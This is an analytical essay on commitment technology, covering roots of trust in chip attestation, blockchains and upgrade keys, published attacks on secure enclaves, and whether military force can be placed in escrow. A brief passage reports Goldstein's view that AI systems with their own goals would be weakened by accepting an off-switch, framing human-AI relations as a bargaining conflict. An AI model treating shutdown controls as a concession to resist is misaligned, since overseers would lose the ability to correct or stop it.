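Following a fixed set of contracts over time would provide better evidence than compiling more lists of thefts. Researchers could register every contract that holds more than $1 million on a given day, record its length, its age, and whether anyone can change it, and then follow them all for three years. If 1,000 short, unchangeable contracts with independently written code had no losses in that time, researchers could be 95% confident that the failure rate for such contracts was below about 0.1% a year. This would be especially strong evidence if AI systems kept getting better at finding flaws during those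 years.

A theft from a short, formally verified contract that had safely held billions would be strong evidence to the contrary. Another theft like Binance's would be much weaker evidence, because it would again involve people and keys. For delegates, the most useful number would be how often principals who have seen the outcome agree that a contract paid the wrong side, including cases where nobody broke in and the code worked as written.

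## Who controls the systems that everyone must trust?

The group that froze Kelp's contracts limited the damage from the theft, but users had to trust the group to use its emergency powers only against thieves. A system's root of trust is the component, key or group that the system relies on but can't check. Critics argue that commitment technology hides the enforcer in the root of trust instead of removing it.

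| System | Root of trust | Who holds it | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection on a shared computer | The computer | Its operator | Run a program that nobody submitted |
| Attestation | The chip's design and the maker's signing key | Intel, AMD or another maker | Certify a fake chip or reject a real one |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The software that checks proofs and, in some systems, a secret created at the start | Developers, or the people who created the secret | Get a false proof accepted |
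| Escrow by smart contract | The validators and their software | Companies that run validators, and software developers | Delay, exclude or sometimes reverse payments |
| Upgradeable contract | The upgrade key | A company or council | Change the rules and take the money |
| Contract that needs an oracle | The oracle | Voters, a company or an AI judge's provider | Choose who gets paid |

The secret behind some zero-knowledge proof systems is the easiest of these to divide among many people. Each person contributes a random number and then deletes it, and nobody can forge a proof unless all of them kept their numbers and pooled them. More than 1,000 people contributed in 2020 to the secret for Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. At the other extreme, a chip maker alone holds its signing key.

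### From a delegate's report to the chip maker's key

Suppose the builder's delegate runs on an AMD processor and sends the surveyor's delegate a signed report of its software. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, trace the signature back to its source:

1. A key unique to the chip signs the report. The chip derives this key from secrets that AMD built into the silicon and from the version of its firmware, so new firmware means a new key.
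2. An intermediate AMD key, which covers one family of processors, signs a certificate for the chip's key.
3. AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. Nothing stands above the root key, so the surveyor's delegate needs a genuine copy of its public half before it starts.

AMD could use the root key to certify a key that had never been inside a chip, though it can't use the root key to read a running enclave remotely. Whoever held the certified key could sign a report that the honest delegate was running while a different one made the decisions. AMD can also revoke a real chip's certificate, which would make the delegate on that chip fail every careful check. Makers also decide when everyone has to update. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel starts the process of adding new security components, and all the other parties have to deploy them. No maker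 is known to have certified a fake chip, but a government could try to order one to.

Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that sells this kind of protection, say that users exchange trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". They consider this better than trusting a cloud company's whole software system and staff, but it also means that a single failure can be enough to defeat the protection. They report that researchers used only software to extract the secret from which an early generation of AMD's protected chips derives its signing keys. The researchers could then forge reports for any firmware version. The first of the flaws they chained together now has a patch.

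### Physical attacks on secure processors

Other researchers have broken attestation with cheap hardware. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. They put a small circuit board, which cost less than 50 euros, between a server's processor and its memory, and accessed data that the processor should have protected. The attack worked on Intel and AMD servers.

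Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University had meanwhile attacked older Intel servers with a method called WireTap. In October they extended it to the newest type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers took an attestation key from an Intel machine rated fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection, by presenting evidence from a different computer.

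| Attack | Makers affected | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel, AMD | Physical access, a device under €50 | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | Physical access, equipment under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| Attack on AMD's security processor, 2025 | AMD | Physical access | AMD issued fixes |
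| Extraction of a chip's secret, 2026 | AMD | Software only | Patch for the first flaw |

AMD says in both *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix because it never claimed to protect against attackers with physical access. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for another physical attack that was equally out of scope, so makers sometimes fix such flaws when they can.

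Chipmakers mostly can't fix the weakness in how server chips encrypt memory. These chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, which lets an observer recognize patterns. An older design for personal computers avoided this, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

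Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against attackers with physical access. Whether he is right depends on the customer. A hospital that rents a protected machine may trust the cloud company's locks and guards. But if the builder's delegate runs on a computer in the builder's own office, the surveyor can't rely on physical security, because the builder is the attacker and has access to the machine.

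Many blockchain services are in the surveyor's position, since they let anyone join with any machine that passes attestation. Secret, a network for private smart contracts, gave every validator's enclave the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues could expose the whole network's secrets through one machine. They also broke the protection of applications built with a toolkit from Phala, the network that hosts Spore.fun's agents. So an agent that its creators can't stop may still be vulnerable to whoever has the hardware.

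The proposed remedies again require trusting an organization. Under Sakurai's design, a company signs a certificate for each chip it guards, and the other side checks that the chip's identity matches the certificate. This adds about five milliseconds. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose similar statements that name a machine's owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a joint register of chips and their locations, and its members must approve each new machine by majority vote.

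The surveyor would then have to trust both the chip's maker and the company that guards the chip. The company guarding the chip can also switch the machine off, and an enclave can't prevent that. If the enclave held the only key to an escrow, a shutdown would leave the money locked.

### What validators can do

On Ethereum, validators lock up ether as a bond, called their stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. A group's power depends on its share:

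- With more than one-third, it can stop blocks from becoming final by refusing to vote. The software then slowly drains the stake of those who don't vote, until the others have two-thirds again.
- With more than half, it can ignore every block that contains a payment it dislikes, and so keep that payment out.
- With two-thirds, it can make blocks final without anyone else.

Reversing a final block is expensive. Two conflicting blocks would each need votes from two-thirds of the stake, so at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of it would have to vote for both. Everyone can see who voted for both, and the software can destroy their stake.

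Even validators with all the stake can't spend Ada's coins without her key. Exchanges and other users run their own software, which rejects any block that breaks the rules. To take her coins, the validators would have to persuade those users to install software with different rules.

Coinbase reported in March 2025 that its validators held 11.4% of all staked ether. Late that year, Lido, a service that pools people's stakes, had about a quarter, although it divides the work among many operators. Coinbase and Lido's operators together had roughly the third needed to block the network, though no company could do so alone.

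The software was more concentrated. In late 2025, about half of Ethereum's validators used the same program, Lighthouse, to follow the chain and vote. That December, a fault in a less popular program, Prysm, cut participation to about 75%, not far above the two-thirds needed for blocks to become final. A similar fault in Lighthouse would have pushed participation below that threshold.

Block building was even more concentrated. Most validators buy ready-made blocks from specialist builders, and two of these, Beaverbuild and Titan, made almost 90% of Ethereum's blocks in the first half of October 2024. Beaverbuild then joined BuilderNet, whose founders wanted several operators to build blocks together without having to trust each other. But BuilderNet relies on Intel's enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of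 its users undetected.

Builders have less power to block a payment than their market share suggests. If a fraction c of blocks excludes a payment, the payment waits 1/(1 − c) blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the average wait is two minutes when c is 90% and 20 minutes when it is 99%. Such delays would rarely defeat an atomic swap with a 24-hour limit. A majority of validators could defeat the swap by rejecting every block that contains the payment.

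The power to order transactions may be worth more than the power to exclude them. When the surveyor and the builder divide ten units, the delegate that commits first gets 9 and the other gets 1, so either would pay a block builder up to 8 units to go first. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, for example by flooding the network so that their rivals' commitments don't arrive.

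### The DAO

The best-known use of the power to change a blockchain's rules came in Ethereum's first year. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and its members would vote on what to finance. In May 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, roughly 14% of the total supply, from more than 11,000 people. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

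The contract paid members before it updated its record of what they were owed, and on June 17 someone began using this flaw to withdraw money repeatedly. The thief took 3.6 million ether, worth over $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone who said they were the thief claimed the ether as a legitimate reward under the code. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety.

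The DAO's own rules kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave everyone time to argue. Ethereum did not have staking yet, so its validators were miners, who competed to add blocks by using computing power. Developers first suggested that miners refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped this plan when researchers pointed out that an attacker could flood the miners with transactions that took work to process and paid them nothing.

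The alternative was a fork, a change of rules that splits a chain in two unless everyone adopts it. Without the thief's signature, the new rules would move about 12 million ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a contract that could only pay refunds. Supporters argued that nearly everyone knew this was theft. Opponents replied that a ledger whose operators undo unpopular results is no better than a bank. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, 87% favored the fork, but holders of less than 6% of all ether took part.

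On July 20, most miners, exchanges and users switched to the new rules. The rest stayed on the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the stolen coins. Everyone who held ether before the split had the same number of coins on both chains.

Ethereum Classic's refusal left it with only a small share of the miners, so controlling a majority of its computing power became cheap. In January 2019 and again in August 2020, attackers rented enough computing power to reverse recent blocks and spend coins twice. By late 2025, all Ethereum Classic coins together were worth less than 1% of those on Ethereum.

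### Freezes and upgrade keys

The fork took more than a month of public argument, but in 2025 the validators of Sui, a newer blockchain, froze stolen funds within hours. On May 22, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, and moved some $60 million to Ethereum. The validators then ignored every transaction from the thief's addresses, which trapped the other $162 million. A transfer on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third of the stake can freeze anyone's coins.

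Recovering the money required new software that allowed a transfer without the thief's signature. Validators and the people who had staked with them voted, and 90.9% of the stake was in favor. Most of the exchange's users presumably welcomed the result. But the vote showed that Sui's roughly 114 validators could take any account's coins if enough of them agreed.

A token's issuer can act without a vote. Tether issues the most widely used digital dollar, and the token's contract lets the company freeze any address, destroy the tokens there and issue new ones. In March 2025, Tether froze about $28 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services. If the surveyor and the builder put these tokens in escrow, Tether can freeze the escrow, even if their contract is well written and the validators are independent.

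Upgrade keys give the same power over whole contracts. Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, has an elected Security Council of twelve people. Any nine of them can replace its software immediately in an emergency, so four can block an emergency repair. Nine dishonest members, or a thief with nine keys, could take everything. Ordinary upgrades take effect after a delay, which gives users who dislike a change time to withdraw.

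### Legal pressure on operators

A government can influence a blockchain through the people who run it. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. By November, nearly 80% of new Ethereum blocks passed through services that excluded the banned transactions. At that level of exclusion, the transactions still went through after an average wait of about a minute.

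A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the main Tornado Cash contracts. Nobody could change or control them after the ceremony in 2020, so the court held that they were nobody's property. That argument would have failed if somebody had kept an upgrade key. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but that August a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two other, more serious charges.

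So operators who can intervene may have to do so on a court's orders, and people who give up that ability may still be punished for what they built.

### Why this power is unlike a sovereign's

Hobbes's sovereign holds every power, and its subjects can't leave. The holders of these roots of trust are usually more limited. For example, AMD can't move money on Ethereum, and Ethereum's validators can't forge an AMD certificate. A system can also require several holders to agree.

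Suppose the builder's delegate runs on chips from three rival makers, and a payment needs matching answers from two of them. If each maker's attestation has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

A system that required all three to agree would be even harder to deceive, but one compromised maker could then block every payment.

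TEE.fail describes one technique that affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia, so the makers may not be independent. All three are also American companies. If there is a 2% chance that one government compels all of them, the risk rises from 0.7% to about 2.7%. Rival makers protect the surveyor best if they answer to different governments and use different designs.

Open hardware removes part of the need for trust. OpenTitan, for example, publishes the complete design of a security chip, so anyone can look for weaknesses or back doors. Outsiders still can't easily check that the factory followed the published design, and publishing it doesn't stop someone from attacking the memory beside the chip.

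These systems differ from a sovereign most in the right to leave. People who opposed the DAO fork kept their coins, their software and a working ledger, Ethereum Classic. But leaving is worth less when most others stay, as later attacks on Ethereum Classic showed. Users also can't take a token like Tether's with them, because when a chain splits, the issuer decides which copy of its tokens it will exchange for dollars.

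### When a root of trust is an enforcer

Hu and Rong ask who can decisively intervene when a system must stop, change or end. That is a good starting point but includes too much, because a cloud company that can switch off the builder's delegate still can't give the builder's money to the surveyor. A root of trust amounts to a third-party enforcer if its holder can do all of these:

1. decide a particular case against one party's will,
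2. apply the decision to assets that the party already has in the system,
3. do so without the agreement of anyone independent, and
4. act before the party can leave with those assets.

Tether meets all four conditions. Sui's validators also met them in May 2025 if they count as one holder, which seems right because 90.9% of the stake acted together within a week. Arbitrum's council meets them in an emergency but not when it makes an ordinary upgrade, because users can leave before the upgrade takes effect.

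The DAO fork does not meet the third and fourth conditions. It worked only because exchanges and thousands of users chose to adopt the new rules, and those who refused kept their coins on the old chain. Block builders can delay a payment but cannot award it to someone else. AMD fails the second condition in most systems because it can vouch for a false delegate but cannot move the money. It would come much closer to being an enforcer if a valid attestation were enough to release an escrow.

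A contract that cannot be changed, needs no oracle and holds ether can pass the test without an enforcer, as long as no group controls most of the stake. Commitment technology therefore doesn't always rely on a hidden enforcer, as critics claim it does, but many of the systems people use do.

The fourth condition is especially hard for escrow to meet because escrow works by preventing withdrawals. A seven-day warning of an upgrade doesn't help a builder whose deposit is locked for 30 days. Developers could solve this by applying new rules only to deals signed after the change. The council would then have no power over money already in escrow, so it couldn't rescue that money if someone found a flaw.

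## Can military force be placed in escrow?

Escrow works only while neither party can take the assets back. A smart contract can often ensure this for money, but military force is harder to place in escrow because armies are designed partly to seize things, and a party may be able to use the forces it still has to retake those it gave up.

### Why a rising power needs a bond

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, works out which settlements two states would both prefer to a costly war. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. If p is 0.3 and war costs each side 0.1, both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.2 and 0.4.

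A settlement that both sides would accept instead of war exists whenever the prize can be divided, the two sides agree on the odds and neither enjoys gambling. But a rising power may be unable to commit to it, which is the problem behind the Thucydides trap. Suppose a rising power, A, and its rival, B, compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes, and A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 in the first period to 0.9 in the second. Both sides value the future prize as much as the present one.

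1. If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning both prizes, which is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
2. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1.
3. In the second period, war is worth only 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 to B. A can demand the whole second prize, and B does no better by refusing.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.0 to B, so it fights now.

A expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from this war. If A instead gave B the first prize and 0.3 of the second, B would get 1.3, the same as from war, and A would get 0.7. A slightly larger share would make B strictly prefer peace. But by the second period, A will be much stronger and can keep the 0.3 without fear of B. To remove that temptation, A would have to post a bond of at least 0.3 in advance, somewhere it could not later seize it.

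This calculation follows Fearon in letting A set the terms. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a condition that doesn't depend on who sets them. In the second period, A can secure 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. That leaves at most 0.2 for B, whose total from waiting is then 1.2, still less than 1.3. In general, bargaining breaks down if the increase in what the rising side can secure by fighting is larger than what peace would save. Here the increase is 0.3 (from 0.5 to 0.8), and peace would save 0.2.

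As Fearon points out, a declining state in this model, here B, attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. A promise from A never to attack would therefore not reassure B unless A also limited its future demands or its future strength. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, B could expect 0.3 from a war in the second period and would no longer need to fight in the first. A rising state can thus gain by limiting its own growth.

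Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914 because Germany's leaders, though they feared Russia's growing strength, seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stay out. He thinks this fear made war more likely but did not cause it alone.

An advantage to striking first can also make peace impossible to enforce. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins 60% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 50% of the prize, and B only if A gets at most 40%, so no split satisfies both. A weapons escrow could create this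 problem if the side that withdrew its weapons first gained a large advantage.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He expects large shifts in power because AI abilities may improve suddenly and AI systems may help improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. For example, if the AI systems accepted an off-switch, they would be weaker in every later negotiation with the people who controlled it.

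### How force differs from money

A buyer doesn't need the money in escrow while waiting for the maps, but a state needs its weapons while a treaty is in force, to deter countries other than its rival. If it can get them back in an hour, its rival is hardly safer than before, but if getting them back takes six months, a third country may attack in the meantime.

Destroying the weapons avoids this dilemma only for a while. Unlike a burned coin, scrapped missiles can be replaced, because the country still has the designs, the engineers and usually the factories. Civilian industry makes rebuilding easier. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. Computers that run ordinary delegates could also run software that directs drones, and a hidden copy of a deleted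 AI model may fit on a few storage drives.

Giving two states' weapons to someone else would create an enforcer, as with the AI guarantor, because whoever held the weapons could give both disarmed states orders. This is a greater risk than in the map sale, where a dishonest holder could steal only the $400.

Victory can also cancel the penalty for breaking an agreement. Suppose that A gets its bond back if it keeps its promise in the second period, but also if it attacks B and wins. Call the bond b. Keeping the promise gives A

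0.7 + b,

while attacking gives it

0.9(1 + b) − 0.1 = 0.8 + 0.9b.

A does better by attacking whenever b is below 1, so to deter an attack, a bond that A can recover by winning must be more than three times as large as one it can't recover. If A were certain to win, attacking would give it 0.9 + b, and no bond would be large enough.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about lawsuits. They argue that people and AI systems can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a suit. They put more hope in ordinary trade. If AI systems could own property and enforce contracts, many small exchanges might eventually make peace worth more than conquest. In the two-period case, B would have no reason to fight if war cost it 0.4 instead of 0.1, perhaps because it would also lose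 trade worth 0.3. But this works only if B expects the trade to continue on decent terms, and a much stronger A could demand most of the profit.

Finally, inspecting military forces can expose their weak points, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of two countries close to war. By contrast, showing the other party a bank balance doesn't make the money easier to steal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's forces were better than most observers believed. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't use this in negotiations because the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

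Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the main obstacle to arms control to be that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also give the inspecting side too great a military advantage. Suppose two equally strong states each hold half of a prize worth 1, and a war for the whole prize would do 0.1 of damage to each. Peace is then worth 0.5 to each state, and war 0.4. If one side's inspectors learn enough to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65%, war becomes worth 0.55 to that side, and it no longer wants to keep the agreement.

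Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches for banned weapons. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most of the Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

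### Hostages and their limits

Rulers once gave hostages as security for treaties, with mixed results. Emperor Charles V captured King Francis I of France in battle in 1525. Under the Treaty of Madrid, signed in January 1526, Francis promised to give up Burgundy and handed over his two eldest sons as security. Once free, he kept Burgundy, declared that he had signed under duress, and joined a new war against Charles. The boys, aged about eight and six when they arrived, spent four years as prisoners. Charles then returned them for a ransom of two million gold crowns, without getting Burgundy.

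Hostages worked better in 1748. Article 9 of the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle required Britain to send two people of rank to France as hostages until Britain returned Cape Breton Island in North America. Britain gave the island back the following year, and the two lords went home. The promise was easy to check, Britain could keep it without great harm, and the hostages were needed only until the handover. Francis, by contrast, had promised to permanently give up territory he thought vital to his kingdom.

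The hostages of 1526 also show that some penalties are weak because carrying them out would hurt the party imposing them. Charles could have harmed the boys, but doing so would have disgraced him and cost him the ransom, so Francis could expect him not to. A smart contract avoids this problem by destroying a deposit automatically.

### Inspectors at the missile factory

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Article XI let each side inspect the other's bases and watch one missile factory continuously for up to 13 years. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah.

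At Votkinsk, the inspectors watched the factory gates instead of touring the production lines. They could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and later X-ray some of the loads. This gave them much of what they needed to check compliance with the treaty while revealing relatively little about how the factory worked. Coe and Vaynman note that the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged the military risk to be small.

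But each side kept the ability to build new missiles after destroying those the treaty banned. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove and keep its nuclear warhead and guidance system. Article XV also allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019.

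The five years between accusation and withdrawal give some support to critics who doubt that anyone will impose a penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to denounce violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it often keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. An automatic penalty might help, but governments would first have to agree on who decides whether a violation has occurred.

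Inspections also depend on continued consent. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty with the United States limiting long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The inspections therefore stopped when the two countries trusted each other least. They had extended the treaty for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records, and it expired in February 2026.

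### Ukraine's disarmament and Russia's reserves

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the codes needed to fire them. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads. It sent them to disarmament facilities in Russia, according to Russia Matters' *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances*, and the last ones left in 1996.

In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows. They also promised to seek immediate help from the Security Council if Ukraine suffered or faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". The four governments would consult if questions arose about these commitments. The memorandum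 has no bond, inspectors or penalty, and Russia can veto action by the Security Council.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Some diplomats had understood from the start that the assurances were weak. Press reports collected in WISE's *NPT and East Europe* quote one as saying that the West could hardly give Ukraine a guarantee it had refused to Poland and Hungary.

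Ukraine's nuclear disarmament is good evidence against trusting written assurances, but it doesn't test escrow, because nobody put anything in escrow. Ukraine irreversibly gave up its warheads, while the other parties had to keep their promises indefinitely, so Ukraine took the risk Hobbes saw in performing first. Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, since it would have had to replace Moscow's controls and maintain the weapons under heavy pressure from both Russia and the West.

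Russia's foreign reserves looked more like a bond. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank held about $300 billion, roughly half its reserves, in currencies and accounts that Western governments could reach. Four days after the invasion, the European Union banned transactions involving those reserves, and the United States and its allies took similar steps. Having that much money within its opponents' reach did not prevent Russia from going to war.

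That should seriously worry anyone who thinks money can deter an invasion, but the reserves lacked several features of a proper bond. No agreement specified in advance that Russia would lose them if it invaded. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said a month later that nobody could have predicted the freeze. If Russia's leaders saw a 10% chance of a freeze on this scale, its expected cost was only $30 billion. They may also have expected to win quickly, after which other countries might have accepted the result and released the money.

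The frozen reserves gave Russia little reason to end the war either. The G7 governments said they would keep the money frozen until Russia paid for the damage it had caused. In early 2025, the World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of Ukraine's recovery at $524 billion, well above the value of the frozen assets. Russia therefore could not get its money back simply by withdrawing, whereas a bond works best when keeping the agreement is enough to recover it.

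The frozen reserves may have been too small. If two great powers were disputing something worth $10 trillion, the bond of 0.3 in the two-period case would be $3 trillion, ten times those reserves.

### Joint approval and hardware that disables itself

Engineers have built weapons that one party can't fire alone. Around 1960, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer had to turn one key to launch a missile, and an American officer had to turn another to arm its warhead. In the 1960s, the United States also began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that require a code from higher command. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

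These systems worked between allies and within a single chain of command. But if A and B are enemies and A needs B's approval to fire a weapon, A can't use it to defend itself against B. This is acceptable only if B can't attack either, so the locks would have to cover every important weapon on both sides. B could also withhold approval when a third country attacked A, or demand a lot in return.

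The two sides could instead give keys to five neutral countries and require any three to agree. A could then defend itself even if B objected, but the neutral countries would become an enforcer, and they might not answer in time. A system that released the weapons automatically when sensors detected an attack would be faster, but a false alarm could arm both sides.

Locks also have to keep working for years while the weapon is held by an owner who wants to remove them. The surveyor could not trust a secure chip in the builder's office, and a state has better laboratories than a builder. Even a lock that nobody can open may not stop the owner from taking the weapon apart and reusing its nuclear material.

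Hardware that needs regular renewal may be more promising for AI. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described how an AI chip could stop working unless it periodically received a new signed license. Two rival powers could require both their signatures for each license. If either refused to sign, both sides' chips should stop at the same time, because a power that could halt its rival's military AI while its own kept running would gain by refusing first.

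This would replace the advantage of striking first with a shared loss. It would do nothing about unlicensed chips, older weapons or human soldiers. A power that was stronger without AI might also be happy to stop everything.

### Disarming in stages

Two sides that disarm in small steps never have to trust each other with much at once. Suppose they are equally strong, each gets half of a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A destroys some weapons first, and B is supposed to follow. Before it does, B gains by attacking only if its chance of winning has risen above 60%. Neither side is therefore tempted to attack as long as no step shifts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

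Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states contest territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly, because they can keep adjusting the border. War can break out if one transfer causes a jump in those odds, for example because it includes a mountain pass. Powell shows that small jumps need not lead to war if fighting always destroys a fraction d of what the states are contesting. War is then certain only if the jump is about d/(1 − d) or more, which is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth.

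Small steps become harder to design near the end of disarmament. Ten hidden missiles make little difference when the other side still has 1,000, but they could decide a war when it has none. Sudden improvements in AI could have the same effect at any stage. The parties will also argue about the order of the steps, and each is likely to propose ones that weaken its rival more than itself. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three purposes of arms control negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once.

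Staged concessions suit a rising power better than a single large one. In the two-period case, a verified limit that kept A's chance of winning at 0.6 would make a bond unnecessary. But the limit has to last, and A has more reason to abandon it as war becomes less harmful to A.

### Bonds abroad and weapons with rules

Assets held by third parties as a bond address the risk that A will break its promises about future demands. The bond has to stay out of A's reach even if A conquers B. If B receives the forfeited bond, A may then seize it. A smart contract that destroys the bond avoids this, but only if A can't capture or frighten the people who report the breach. Several holders in different parts of the world would be harder to intimidate than one, but they would also be slower to agree that A had forfeited the bond, and A might offer some of them a share of it.

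Locked weapons can't defend their owner. The proposals for treaty-following agents and for AI guarantors between rival powers address this by putting weapons under the control of a treaty-bound AI, which would let them fire at an invader but not take part in an invasion. The AI would have to determine which side attacked first, when each will blame the other and may forge evidence. A shared arbitrator could decide, if it could do so in minutes. Even then, the owner could keep other weapons that obey every order.

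| Proposal | Part of the problem it could solve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Surprise attack with the locked weapons | Defense when approval doesn't come |
| Hardware that disables itself | Use after an agreement has lapsed | Owners with time to bypass it |
| Staged disarmament | Large, sudden shifts in power | Rebuilding, and weapons hidden near the end |
| Assets held by third parties | Broken promises about future demands | Prizes worth more than any bond |
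| Treaty-bound AI | Defending without being able to attack | Undeclared weapons, and proof of who attacked |

Combining a bond with inspections would help, since the bond could discourage rebuilding while inspectors watched the factories. Together they would only have to make rearmament slower than the other side's response, not impossible. If side A needs 12 months to rebuild its forces, and side B needs three months to notice and six more to rebuild its own, A gains little by cheating. If AI cut A's rebuilding time to four months while B still needed nine, the same agreement would be dangerous.

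### A test between real rivals

A convincing demonstration would need two states that fear each other, because the dual-key missiles worked between allies, who had little reason to cheat. The two rivals could begin with something limited, such as the AI chips that control military drones along one border. Both would install the same locks, and each would give some locked chips to its best engineers for a year, with a large reward for making the chips work without a license.

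Four results would matter. The engineers should need longer to defeat the locks than the other side needs to notice and respond. Each side should be able to defend the border against a simulated attack while its rival withholds approval. Inspectors should find chips that a separate team has hidden. Officers who plan a mock attack after reading the inspectors' reports should do no better than officers who haven't read them, since otherwise the inspections are revealing military secrets.

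Governments might agree to such a test only at unusual moments. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, because rivals become less sure of each other's intentions and some then risk an agreement with intensive verification.

Passing the test would show that enemies can lock up a limited kind of force. Stronger evidence would come from a crisis in which one side had become able to win a war and had a strong reason to start one, but could not get its weapons back in time. If that side broke the locks, seized the bond or brought out uncounted weapons, the demonstration would have failed, however well the hardware had worked in the laboratory.
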